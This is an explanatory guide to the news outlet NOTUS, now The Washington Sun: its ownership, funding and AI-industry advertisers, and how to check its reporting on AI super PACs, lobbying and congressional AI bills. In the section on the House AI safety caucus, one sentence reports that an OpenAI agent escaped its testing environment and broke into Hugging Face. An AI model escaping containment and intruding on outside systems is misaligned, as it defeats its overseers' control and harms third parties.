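# NOTUS (now The Washington Sun) and its reporting on AI policy

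## Who owns, funds and writes for NOTUS

NOTUS, short for News of the United States, is a news site that covers the federal government from Washington. Robert Allbritton, a founder of the political news site Politico, launched it in January 2024. On September 9, 2026, it took the name The Washington Sun and added local news, sports, food and weather. It matters to people who follow AI policy largely because of who reads it. Allbritton says his target audience is the 8,000 to 10,000 people who make federal regulation and whom companies pay heavily to reach. He told Columbia Journalism Review, for its profile *A Star Is Born* (2026), that more than 90% of House offices and 80% of Senate offices receive its morning newsletter. These are the publisher's own figures, but the congressional staff the magazine asked had the same impression.

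### History and names

Allbritton sold Politico to the German publisher Axel Springer in 2021 for about a billion dollars. In May 2023 he committed $20 million to the new Allbritton Journalism Institute (AJI), which its founding announcement, *Robert Allbritton Launches Non-Profit Educational Organization to Provide Practical Training* (2023), described as both a school and a newsroom. He modeled it on teaching hospitals, and wanted young reporters to learn by covering Congress under supervision, as young doctors learn by treating patients. The first ten trainees, called fellows, started that September. NOTUS launched four months later to publish their work, led by Tim Grieve, who had been an editor at Politico under Allbritton.

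For its first year the site had no chief executive. In March 2025 the Allbritton Journalism Institute (2025) hired one, Arielle Elliott, formerly of Bloomberg, to develop a business and revenue strategy. By that autumn NOTUS had dozens of employees, and Allbritton said it would break even within several months.

In February 2026 The Washington Post laid off hundreds of journalists, ended most of its sports coverage and cut back on local news. A group of Post reporters asked Grieve for either an investor for a new publication or jobs, and he texted their request to Allbritton. Allbritton replied "Take em all," according to Columbia Journalism Review. He planned to invest about $10 million initially and to double the NOTUS newsroom.

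Choosing a new name took longer than hiring the staff. NOTUS Media, the company behind the site, applied in February 2026 to trademark "The Washington Sun", as Tani (2026) first reported in *Politico founder plots new Washington newspaper war* for the news site Semafor. In April, Grieve instead announced the name The Star, after the Washington Star, a newspaper that Allbritton's father had owned in the 1970s and that closed in 1981. Dovid Efune, the owner of the New York Sun, already held the Washington Star trademark, and an online outlet had been using it since 2023. Efune's company sued on May 28. According to National Law Review's summary of the complaint, NOTUS had approached him in March and April about buying the trademark and then broke off the talks.

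On June 2, one day before the planned relaunch, Judge Rossie D. Alston Jr. of the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency ban that holds until a court can hear the matter in full. He acknowledged that courts should grant such orders sparingly, but granted this one because Efune's company had shown that it would probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm and that the ban was in the public interest, National Law Review reported. The next hearing was due on July 22, but Efune's company dropped the case on June 18 "with prejudice", which means that it cannot bring the same claim again. *Washington Star Drops Suit Against NOTUS After Winning Ban* (2026), from Bloomberg Law, described this as a possible sign of a settlement. According to *Robert Allbritton* (Gelb, 2026), a profile in the local paper The Georgetowner,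 Allbritton didn't think the lawsuit was worth fighting. The outlet went back to the name it had applied for in February.

Articles from April and May 2026, including the Columbia Journalism Review profile, call the outlet The Star, a name it never launched under because of the dispute. This can confuse anyone searching the archives.

The Washington Sun opened with 110 people in its newsroom, up from 45 at the start of the year, according to New York Times figures cited in *Washington Sun Launches With 28 Washington Post Veterans* (Katz, 2026). At least 28 of them, about a quarter, had worked at The Washington Post, according to the columnist Dana Milbank, who is one of the 28. Others include Paul Kane, who covered Congress for the Post, and Jeff Stein, its former chief economics correspondent. More than half the newsroom had therefore arrived within nine months, so any reputation NOTUS earned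 in 2024 or 2025 rests on work done before most of the current staff joined.

### The charity and the company

Many articles describe the outlet as a nonprofit. That was accurate at the start, and it is doubtful now.

At first, the school, AJI, and its news site, NOTUS, were hard to tell apart. In December 2023, Allbritton described the planned site to Semafor as "a non-profit newsroom". The *AJI Online Terms of Use* (2023), from the same month, treated AJI "together with NOTUS" as a single "Company" in its agreement with visitors. On its original About page, NOTUS said "We're nonprofit" and described itself as a product of AJI.

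NOTUS still called itself a nonprofit newsroom in 2025, on a page that invites other newsrooms to reprint its stories and mentions a programme that began that February. By October, the standard description in its announcements no longer included the word. The version published that month by Spotlight PA (2025), a Pennsylvania newsroom, uses "nonprofit" only for AJI. NOTUS also removed the word from its About page, which now lists a contact for advertising and sponsorship. A chief executive was hired during the same months, and the changes are probably related.

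The trademark application of February 2026 is an early public trace of the separate company. The lawsuit in May named NOTUS Media, LLC as the defendant, and NOTUS's *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated on June 1, names the same company as the collector of readers' data. The outlet stopped presenting itself as a nonprofit at some point between February and October 2025, and it had a company behind it by February 2026 at the latest. The exact date of the ownership change, if there was a single date, is less clear. TheWrap's *Washington Post Columnist Dana Milbank, Several Reporters Join NOTUS* still called NOTUS a "nonprofit outlet" in March 2026.

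NOTUS is "for profit" in the sense that it tries to make money. In its job advertisements, it calls itself "a new media company" and offers its sales staff quarterly bonuses. But according to Columbia Journalism Review, all profits go into an endowment that Allbritton has set up for AJI, a charity.

A limited liability company (LLC) can belong to a private person or to a charity, so the legal form alone does not show whether the company is a nonprofit. If AJI were the sole owner, US tax law would normally treat the company as part of AJI, and calling it a "nonprofit" would be defensible. If Allbritton or his family own it, the word is wrong. AJI is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the standard American form of charity, so it must make its annual tax returns public. Those returns include a schedule of related organisations, which is the place to check who owns the company. Until someone has checked,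 the safe description is a commercial news company tied to a nonprofit school.

A 501(c)(3) charity may not support or oppose candidates for office, and its public tax return lists its income, its largest expenses and the pay of its top staff. A private company has no such duties. The school therefore still has to disclose its finances this way, but the outlet, despite its old nonprofit status, does not.

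Management has separated too. Grieve was once both executive director of the Allbritton Journalism Institute (AJI) and editor in chief of NOTUS, but Kevin Grant, formerly AJI's chief fundraiser, has since taken over the school. Allbritton is still president of AJI and publisher of NOTUS. Some staff duties also continued to overlap. The advertisement for a NOTUS copy editor listed editing AJI's news releases and fundraising pitches as part of the job.

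### Fellows, staff and the AI beat

The fellowship lasts two years. In June 2026 the Allbritton Journalism Institute (AJI, 2026) announced its fourth class, 12 people chosen from more than 600 applicants. Fellows pay no tuition, and donors to AJI cover teaching costs. The outlet pays each fellow a stipend of $60,000 a year for reporting. The first class received the same amount in 2023, so the stipend's real value has fallen.

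When the programme began, fellows took a four-week course in ethics, newsgathering and writing, then went straight to work under experienced editors. Each covered a wide range of subjects and one state's delegation in Congress. An AI story in NOTUS may therefore come from a reporter whose regular job is to follow a single state's senators and representatives, and who is likely to know the politicians better than the technology. None of AJI's short profiles of the 12 new fellows lists AI or technology as a past beat. The fellows' experience is in city government, immigration, education, health policy and courts.

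Two fellows, Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto, wrote the site's best-known story with an AI angle, the May 2025 report on false citations in a federal health document. The story led reporters to ask the White House whether AI had helped write the document. Another fellow, Ben T.N. Mause, exposed the shortcomings of Georgia's new electronic filing system for campaign finance and lobbying, and the state scrapped its plans for the system several weeks later.

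Grieve has the clearest background in the subject among the permanent staff. He was the founding editor in chief of Protocol, a technology news site, according to the *AJI Staff* page of the Allbritton Journalism Institute. Deirdre Walsh, who came from the public radio network NPR in January 2026, leads coverage of Congress, with George Cahlink as her deputy, so they are responsible for reporting on AI bills. Jeff Dooley, formerly of the Post, runs local news and sports and plans to cover fights over data centers in the Washington suburbs. Allbritton and Grieve also tried to recruit Drew Harwell, a technology reporter at the Post, Tani reported in March.

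Before the expansion, the newsroom had 20 fellows and 20 experienced journalists. AJI has usually taken ten fellows a year. With 12 arriving in 2026, a newsroom of 110 would have about 22 fellows, or one in five. A story in The Washington Sun is therefore much less likely than an old NOTUS story to be written by a trainee. This means more experienced reporters but not necessarily better stories, since fellows produced several of the stories that built the site's reputation.

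### Where the money comes from

Allbritton is still the main financial backer. Besides the $20 million for AJI and about $10 million for the expansion, he has told people he will invest a significant amount for years, according to Tani. He can draw on the sale of Politico, which brought in about $1 billion, and the sale of his family's television stations. He is also executive chairman of Perpetual Capital Partners, a private investment firm in Virginia.

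AJI also raises money from others. When it introduced its advisory board, it named as supporters Arnold Ventures, the Google News Initiative, the Freedom Forum, the Schmidt Family Foundation, the Posner Foundation, the Henry L. Kimelman Family Foundation and the Sandpiper Fund, along with more than 350 individual donors. John Kimelman, a trustee of the Kimelman foundation, sits on the advisory board. Grant raised $2.5 million in his first year as fundraiser.

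Part of this money pays for the Washington Bureau Initiative, which supplies Washington stories to local news outlets that cannot afford a correspondent there. It began in February 2025 with a $500,000 grant from the Google News Initiative, Google's programme for supporting journalism, according to the Allbritton Journalism Institute's *NOTUS Launches "Washington Bureau Initiative" to Serve Local Communities*. According to NOTUS's *Washington Bureau Initiative* page, NOTUS assigns a full-time fellow to report for each partner, leads the selection and editing of stories, and publishes them at the same time as the partner. The partner pays part of the cost and commits for a year, with a second year possible. Outside grants can cover the partner's share, as one from a community foundation in Berks County did for Spotlight PA. The programme grew to 13 publications in October 2025, including Mississippi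 Today, The Assembly in North Carolina and THE CITY in New York.

Under this arrangement, the same story can appear in both NOTUS and a newspaper in Oklahoma or Louisiana, and a researcher could mistake it for two independent reports. One set of editors leads the work on it, so it should count as one report.

Subscriptions are the newest source of revenue. Allbritton expects them to eventually bring in half of revenue, perhaps more, at a price below the Post's, but this is still only a plan. Edward Wasserman, a former dean of the journalism school at the University of California, Berkeley, told Columbia Journalism Review that he could not see the economic base for the combination of national and local news.

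The remaining source of money is advertising, which involves AI companies directly. Washington publications depend unusually heavily on "public affairs" advertisements, which companies buy to influence officials rather than to sell a product to the public. Technology companies are among the largest buyers, and people in the business believe that they have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such advertising to hold off regulation. By the time of its sale, Politico was charging an average of $300,000 for a week's sponsorship of its Playbook newsletter. NOTUS wanted the same customers. In a job posting for a director of partnerships, it sought someone to design campaigns that would advance clients' "corporate reputation, business and advocacy goals".

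One of those customers was Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, which sponsored a week of the NOTUS newsletter in the spring of 2026. One of its messages promised that Anthropic would cover the increases in electricity prices that its data centers cause, an active political issue at the time. Another, promoting Claude, appeared just after a reported item on what a Democratic takeover of Congress might mean for AI regulation, an issue in which Anthropic has a large stake.

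### The conflict of interest

The outlet reports on how AI companies try to shape the law, while taking money from some of those companies and from people close to them. Google pays for part of the Washington Bureau Initiative, and Anthropic buys advertising from the outlet. The Schmidt Family Foundation, the charity of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also supports the initiative.

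None of this is evidence that a sponsor has ever changed a story. The more likely danger is that editors don't assign a story, or trim a critical paragraph without quite knowing why, which would be hard to detect from outside. A half-million-dollar grant that launched a programme creates more dependence than a week's sponsorship, which is a short commercial deal that either side can decline to repeat. However, that programme covers local delegations in Congress, not technology.

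"We call it like we see it," NOTUS writes on its About page, "no matter whose narrative it fits." The page has no rules on whether a sponsor may see a story before publication, whether sales staff may speak to editors about coverage, or whether a story about a funder must mention the funding. The closest thing to a working rule is in the terms of the Washington Bureau Initiative, which give NOTUS the lead over assignments and editing, but those terms cover its partner newsrooms and not its donors.

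Switching to a competitor would not remove the problem, because the same kind of advertising sustains Politico, Punchbowl, Semafor, Axios and Puck, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A sensible reader of a story about Google or Anthropic in NOTUS or The Washington Sun will look for a line disclosing the outlet's relationship with the company, and will give more weight to claims based on public documents than to claims based on the outlet's judgement of what matters.

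### Terms in its AI coverage

Much of the outlet's reporting on AI policy concerns money and legislation, and a few terms recur. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report what it raises, spends and holds to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance, in public reports known as FEC filings. These name the donors, but a donor may be an organisation that keeps its backers private. Organisations that lobby the federal government file lobbying disclosures with Congress every quarter. These list the issues and bills involved but give only one spending total for the quarter, so they usually do not show how much a company spent on AI lobbying alone. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In AI policy it refers to proposals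 in Congress to block or limit states' AI laws, either by replacing them with a national standard or by forbidding states to regulate AI.

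## Checking its stories on AI money and lobbying

In its stories on AI money, NOTUS often used figures from both public filings and the organizations that raise the money, and readers can check only the filings. The numbers don't add up in its January 30, 2026 story on Leading the Future, the super PAC network funded by AI executives and investors, so that story is a good one to practice on.

### Leading the Future and the missing $20 million

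NOTUS (2026) reported that the network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and entered 2026 with $70 million in cash. Both figures came from the committee. The story also gave the cash held by each super PAC, from FEC filings made that afternoon. Leading the Future had $39.3 million, Think Big, which backs Democrats, had nearly $5.4 million, and American Mission, which backs Republicans, had $5 million. NOTUS presented these amounts, which total $49.7 million, as parts of the $70 million but did not say where the rest was.

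The first step in checking this is to find the committee on the FEC's website. Searching by ID number (C00916114 for Leading the Future) is safer than searching by name, because some names are similar. American Mission has a state-level counterpart called American Mission Florida, and a super PAC called Building America is separate from Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm.

The next step is to compare the dates. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers August 15, when the super PAC was formed, to December 31, 2025. That fits the period in the NOTUS story, so timing doesn't explain the gap. A difference in dates easily could have, because cash figures go out of date fast. Leading the Future's next report put its cash at $51.1 million at the end of March, and by the end of June it was down to $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps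 $31M ready for the midterms*.

The second page of the filing separates money raised from money held. Leading the Future took in $50,310,579, paid out $11,039,408 and had $39,271,172 left. The FEC (2026) also publishes a table of every super PAC's totals for the year, which makes it easy to add the affiliates:

| Super PAC | Received in 2025 | Part that came from Leading the Future | Cash on December 31 |
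|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50.31 million | none | $39.27 million |
| Think Big | $5.50 million | $5.00 million | $5.38 million |
| American Mission | $5.25 million | $5.00 million | $4.99 million |
| Total | $61.06 million | $10.00 million | $49.64 million |

NOTUS correctly reported the cash in each super PAC. On the same day, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), using only the filings, put the combined cash of Leading the Future and its affiliated groups at $49.6 million. That differs from NOTUS's figure for the same network by $20 million.

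None of the three super PACs held the other $20 million. The committee's total also covered nonprofit advocacy groups, so the money was most likely in Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which can take part in politics without naming its donors. No FEC filing shows what the group holds. Its annual tax return should eventually show its year-end assets, but not its donors. Until someone has read that return, the $70 million is the network's own claim, and public records support about 70% of it.

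The filing also contradicts NOTUS on one point. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and Build American AI, but the last page of the filing lists a single donation to Build American AI, of $500,000, and the next quarter's report lists none. If Build American AI did hold about $20 million, nearly all of it must have come from other donors. NOTUS also gave American Mission's cash as $5.25 million in one paragraph, which is the amount the group raised, and $5 million in another.

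The $125 million is harder to support than the $70 million. The three super PACs raised $51 million from outside the network, which leaves $74 million that doesn't appear in any federal election filing. If the network had received $125 million and still had $70 million, it had spent $55 million in under five months, and the super PACs account for less than $1 million of that. The nonprofit could have spent the rest, but it seems more likely that the $125 million included money that had been promised but not yet received. Leading the Future received another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, which should have brought the network's total to at least $150 million, but in April the network announced a total of "more than $140 million", according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

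### Counting the same money twice

The receipts in the table add up to $61 million, but that total counts $10 million twice, once when Leading the Future received it and again when its two affiliates did. The double-counted amount grew in 2026, as Leading the Future sent the same affiliates another $10 million in the first quarter and $20 million in the second.

The rival network, Public First, has the same structure. Its main super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter and passed $3.3 million of it to an affiliate, Jobs and Democracy PAC.

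Double counting is harder to spot in donor lists. When a partnership gives money, the recipient's report lists the gift under the firm's name and then attributes it to individual partners. Leading the Future's year-end filing lists $25 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, then $12.5 million each from its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, but these entries all describe one $25 million gift. NOTUS named the firm as a donor but gave amounts only for the two men, so it did not count the money twice.

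In a May complaint to the FEC, the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, said that wealthy investors had spent over $125 million funding the network. Its list of donors adds up to $125.1 million, but only because it counts $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from each founder. The filings support about $75 million. The complaint's total happens to match the one the network announced in January, so a researcher could easily take one as confirmation of the other.

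The complaint is more useful on where the money goes. Leading the Future has reported no election advertising of its own, so its filings alone would suggest that it stayed out of the campaign. Its affiliates buy the ads and must report them within a day or two. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), from June, lists $220,617 for media and text messages in the race of Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican, all paid to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. According to the Campaign Legal Center, nearly all of American Mission's spending goes to that company, and nearly all of Think Big's goes to another. Both companies were formed on October 30, 2025 and use mail centers in Nevada as addresses. The Campaign Legal Center alleges that they exist to hide the vendors who do the work. Although the allegation is unproven, it makes the filings weak evidence of who made an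 ad, but they are still good evidence of which candidate it concerned.

### The two networks and Alex Bores

NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, also from January 2026, covers plans more than filings. It reported that Leading the Future would spend over $100 million on the midterms and that Public First would spend $50 million. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member and former engineer at the data company Palantir who was running for an open seat in Congress. Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the first state AI safety laws.

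Bores got the most space. He described the $100 million as a venture capital investment, since the returns to the industry "could be trillions". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who founded Public First, also gave an interview. He said his side had $50 million and 85% of public sentiment, against $100 million and 15% for the other. The nearest evidence in the story is a Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development, which is not the same as 85% support for Public First. The story gives Leading the Future's side in two sentences from a written statement by its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, about the need for a national framework and the race with China. The imbalance may only reflect who was willing to talk, but the reader learns much more about Bores's and Carson's reasoning than about Leading the Future's.

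The story named several of Leading the Future's donors and none of Public First's. Anthropic later disclosed a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit in that network, and was still its only disclosed donor in April. NOTUS also didn't mention Bores's opponents or their views on AI, or ask how much of either pledge was already in the bank.

That last question matters because readers can easily mistake pledges for spending. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) reported in August that the founders had put $100 million towards the effort. By December 31, Leading the Future had received $50.1 million in contributions, and its two affiliates had spent about $362,000 on election advertising. On the other side, Carson told Axios in April that Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash, which no public filing can confirm.

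In June, Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (about 42%) supporting or opposing Bores.

NOTUS had suggested that the race could test whether money can make Congress less wary of AI. It was a poor test because both sides had plenty of money. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backed Bores, received about $13 million in the second quarter and ended it with $1.3 million. Nearly $10 million of its money came from Public First Action, a nonprofit, so its FEC report doesn't identify the people or companies behind that sum. Anthropic has stipulated that its donations cannot be used on elections, according to Sledge, but the super PAC's filing can't show whether the nonprofit kept Anthropic's donations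 separate.

After the primaries, the networks pulled back. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and that the larger network was spending mostly in safe seats. After the election, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A reader who had followed only the race NOTUS picked out would have concluded the opposite about who was winning.

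### Spending and influence

Super PACs often publish their win rates, but these are weak evidence of influence because a group that backs candidates in safe seats will win most of its races however much it spends.

In Texas, for example, American Mission stayed out of the first round of a Republican primary around Lubbock, in which Tom Sell won 40% of the vote, more than double any rival's share. It then spent about $579,000 supporting him in the opening weeks of the runoff, The Texas Tribune reported. If he went on to win, the spending would explain little of his victory. Its effect is less clear in the case of Chris Gober, whom NOTUS mentioned in its January 30 story. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf in an open primary, which he won. The ad that the Tribune described presented him as a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI, so his victory is weak evidence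 of what voters think of AI policy.

Scholars disagree about what the money does after an election. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told the Tribune that it would certainly affect how members of Congress vote. Brian Roberts, of the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the groups mostly elect people who already agree with them. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice said that politicians who received nothing may still avoid angering an industry that could spend against them next time. FEC filings can't show who is right. If Vandewalker is right, some of the influence comes from money the networks never spend, which is a reason to take large cash balances seriously even when the networks run few ads.

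### Lobbying totals

Lobbying disclosures are simpler than super PAC filings, but NOTUS readers can still overinterpret them. In *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress*, Larreal, Dayak and Lozada (2026) reviewed disclosures for the last quarter of 2025 to see who was lobbying on data centers. They reported lobbying spending of more than $4 million by Amazon, more than $2 million by Oracle, more than $1 million by OpenAI and $2.33 million by the Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric companies.

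These totals cover all of each organization's federal lobbying, not just lobbying on data centers. The story is fairly careful about this, noting that Google's $3.4 million filing mentions data centers only once, and in a foreign context. The headline is looser, describing AI and utility interests as spending millions "to support data center boom". The gap between total lobbying and data center lobbying can be large. The Data Center Coalition spent more than $500,000, of which the story ties $50,000 specifically to data centers.

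NOTUS's figure for OpenAI is only just compatible with later reporting. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) described the roughly $1 million OpenAI spent in the following quarter, the first of 2026, as its highest ever, and Fortune (2026) gave the exact amount as $1.02 million. If that was a record, OpenAI can have spent only slightly more than $1 million in the quarter that NOTUS covered.

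OpenAI has filed under two names, which may also explain the difference. In the second quarter of 2025, its for-profit company reported $620,000 and its nonprofit arm a separate $150,000, according to Axios (2025). Fortune's comparison with the year before uses only the for-profit company's figures. If NOTUS added the two together, its total could be well above $1 million without contradicting the other reported figures. Readers who need the exact figure can search the Senate's public lobbying database for the forms filed under both names.

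The spending figures on the forms are approximate. ProPublica notes in the guide to its lobbying database that organizations round their spending to the nearest $10,000, and that some include money that doesn't belong there, such as spending on lobbying state governments. A company's own report should include what it pays outside lobbying firms. Those firms file reports too, so adding the amounts they report to the company's total counts that money twice.

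The NOTUS figures are also nearly a year old, and spending has risen quickly since. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, and more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), so the AI companies still spend less on lobbying than the biggest technology firms.

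### Capitol Gains

NOTUS has also examined lawmakers' own finances. *Capitol Gains*, by Giorno, Benavides-Colón and colleagues, estimated the net worth of US senators and of House members from the delegations NOTUS covers for its local partner newsrooms. Those House members aren't a representative sample, so their results can't support claims about the whole House.

The data come from the financial disclosures that members of Congress file each year. The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 and the later STOCK Act require these disclosures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Limit Member of Congress Financial Activities in the 119th Congress*. Members report most values in broad ranges, so NOTUS calculated each member's lowest and highest possible net worth and took the midpoint.

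Suppose a senator reports one asset worth between $1,000,001 and $5 million and one debt of between $250,001 and $500,000. The lowest possible net worth is the smallest asset value minus the largest debt, or $500,001. The highest is the largest asset value minus the smallest debt, or $4,749,999. The midpoint is $2,625,000, but the senator's actual net worth could be more than $2 million higher or lower. NOTUS's explanation of its method reverses the second subtraction, which would give this senator an upper limit of minus $4,749,999. This is probably a slip in the wording.

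Some of NOTUS's choices push its estimates down. It counted any asset reported as "over $50 million" as exactly $50 million and left out assets of undetermined value. Members also don't have to report a home that earns no rent. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the richest members, and small differences in rank mean little.

The main limitation of net worth figures for AI policy is that they don't show what a person owns. Of two senators worth $5 million each, one could hold farmland and the other Nvidia shares, and only the second would have a direct stake in rules on chip exports. To find technology holdings, a reader has to check the individual assets and trades in the disclosures, which the House and Senate post online. The disclosures cover the previous calendar year, so a lawmaker may have sold the shares long before a vote on AI.

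## Checking its stories on AI in Congress

The outlet's stories on AI legislation rest mostly on interviews with members of Congress and their staff. An interview can establish what someone thought on a given day, and sometimes why, but not what a bill would do or whether it will pass. The person interviewed often hasn't read the bill. Readers need Congress.gov, the official database, for the text and progress of bills, and the roll calls that each chamber publishes for votes.

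### The House AI safety caucus

On November 23, 2026, The Washington Sun covered the new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a voluntary group of House members with no power to pass or block anything. The author had joined the outlet through the AJI fellowship. The story's main statements need different kinds of checking:

| Statement | Type | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The caucus has 26 members: 19 Democrats and seven Republicans | Fact | The list of names in the launch announcement |
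| George Whitesides, a California Democrat and co-chair, wants a "rapid response" team | A founder's aim | Briefings that the caucus holds after an AI incident |
| Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and co-chair, hopes for a bill on the president's desk in the first half of 2027 | A founder's hope | A "Presented to President" entry on Congress.gov by June 30, 2027 |
| Members are divided, as the headline promises | The reporter's judgment | Members' letters, the bills they sponsor and their votes |

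The Sun's membership figure is slightly off. Rep. George Whitesides' announcement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), names 26 founding members in addition to the three co-chairs, the third of whom is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. That makes 29 people, 21 Democrats and eight Republicans. Smalley's story for the cybersecurity site The Record, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026), also gives 26, but she worked from the same announcement, so her figure doesn't confirm the Sun's.

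No neutral list can confirm the number, because the official register, the Committee on House Administration's *118th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2024), lists only each caucus's officers and leaves membership lists to the caucuses. Caucuses must also register again in every new Congress, so any count from November 2026 needs checking again after January.

The caucus is bipartisan, but its eight Republicans are fewer than 4% of the party's House members, and three of them are from Utah. Its membership is weak evidence of what most House Republicans think.

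Whitesides's "rapid response" team is more modest than it sounds. According to the announcement, the caucus would bring in AI developers, outside experts and officials to brief members after a serious incident. The announcement's main example is from July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A House caucus can't hire its own staff, so members' offices would have to do the work. Whitesides also has a bill to promote, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which he introduced with Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican who joined the caucus. According to Whitesides's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the bill would track how capable advanced AI systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own.

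Beyer's hope is the statement most likely to mislead, because its date makes it look like a forecast. He was also hopeful in early 2024, when he said a House task force would narrow 191 pending AI bills down to five or ten that Congress could pass that year, according to MeriTalk, a government technology site. In 2025, he was optimistic that Congress would act on the task force's recommendations later that year, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025). By February 2026, the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted AI law. The odds may be better in 2027, since Democrats won both houses in November, but a strong AI bill would still need President Trump's signature, as Transformer pointed out after the election.

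The public positions of two founding members support the headline's claim of divisions. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was a main proponent of the 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws. Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) published a letter from lawmakers strongly opposing any revival of it. Both are already among the chairs of the older Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, as is Beyer, so the new caucus is the "first" only in its focus on safety.

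The Record published its story on November 19, the day of the launch and four days before the Sun's. It drew on the announcement and a one-page summary from the caucus, with no interviews, and included polling in which 43% of voters trusted neither party to manage AI. Beyer's target date isn't in the announcement. The Sun's story is therefore the better source for what the co-chairs expect, while the announcement is better for who they are and what they have agreed to do.

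### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, the first of several attempts to preempt such laws. Around the time of the vote, NOTUS published *Hawley Says He’ll ‘Do Everything I Can to Kill’ the AI Provision*, for which Samuel Larreal, an AJI fellow, spoke to six senators. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, promised to fight the ban, while Republicans Ted Cruz of Texas and Mike Rounds of South Dakota liked the idea. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, was "not inclined" to support it, and California's two Democratic senators wanted to read it first. None of the six said they'd had time to study the text closely.

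Larreal's main finding, that the ban was in trouble in the Senate, was correct. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Most of the senators had expected the ban to fail because it violated the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget measures out of the special budget bills that the Senate can pass by simple majority. But Cruz led a rewrite of the ban to comply with that rule before the vote, as the legal blog Inside Privacy explained.

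The Texas Tribune (2025) was a better guide to the outcome in late June because it counted votes. Most of the 47 Democrats seemed ready to strike the ban, so only a handful of the 53 Republicans had to join them. The privacy association IAPP covered the final days, when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a compromise with Cruz and abandoned it within 24 hours. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, then sponsored the amendment that removed the ban. The NOTUS story put Hawley in the headline and didn't mention Blackburn or Cantwell.

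NOTUS's May interviews provide context that the roll call lacks. Cruz told Larreal that the ban was "sound policy", and Rounds said he supported the concept. Both then voted to remove it, probably because it was certain to lose by that point. The vote shows that 99 senators were willing to drop this ban from this bill, but some of them may still support preemption. Matsui's letter called the vote a "clear, bipartisan message", which is the reading an opponent of the ban would prefer. Readers of those interviews would have been less surprised when the idea came back within months.

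They would also have seen that a sponsor's confidence was misplaced. Obernolte told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had written the House language to fit the Byrd rule, "so I think it has a good chance". He knew the text better than anyone else in the story but also had the most reason to sound confident.

The NOTUS story is unreliable on the text of the ban. It describes a ban on "new" state regulations, but the House version would also have stopped states from enforcing AI laws they already had. It also reports that efforts to regulate AI in Colorado and California had not yet succeeded. Colorado's governor had in fact signed a broad AI law a year earlier, though it had not taken effect. Both mistakes make the ban look less sweeping than it was.

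### Later attempts at preemption

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to preempt state AI laws, through the annual defense bill. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported in early December that they had left preemption out of the final version, and that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they would look for another way to pass it. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. An order can direct federal agencies to challenge states or withhold money from them, but it can't repeal a state's law. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025), some Republican governors and Trump supporters saw the White House's approach as a giveaway to AI companies.

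Rounds was still on the same side by then, but he spoke more favorably of the states. He told Government Technology that states "do a very good job of looking out for their local concerns" and that a national policy could borrow some of their ideas. Citing only his May interview would make him sound more hostile to state laws than he was by the end of the year.

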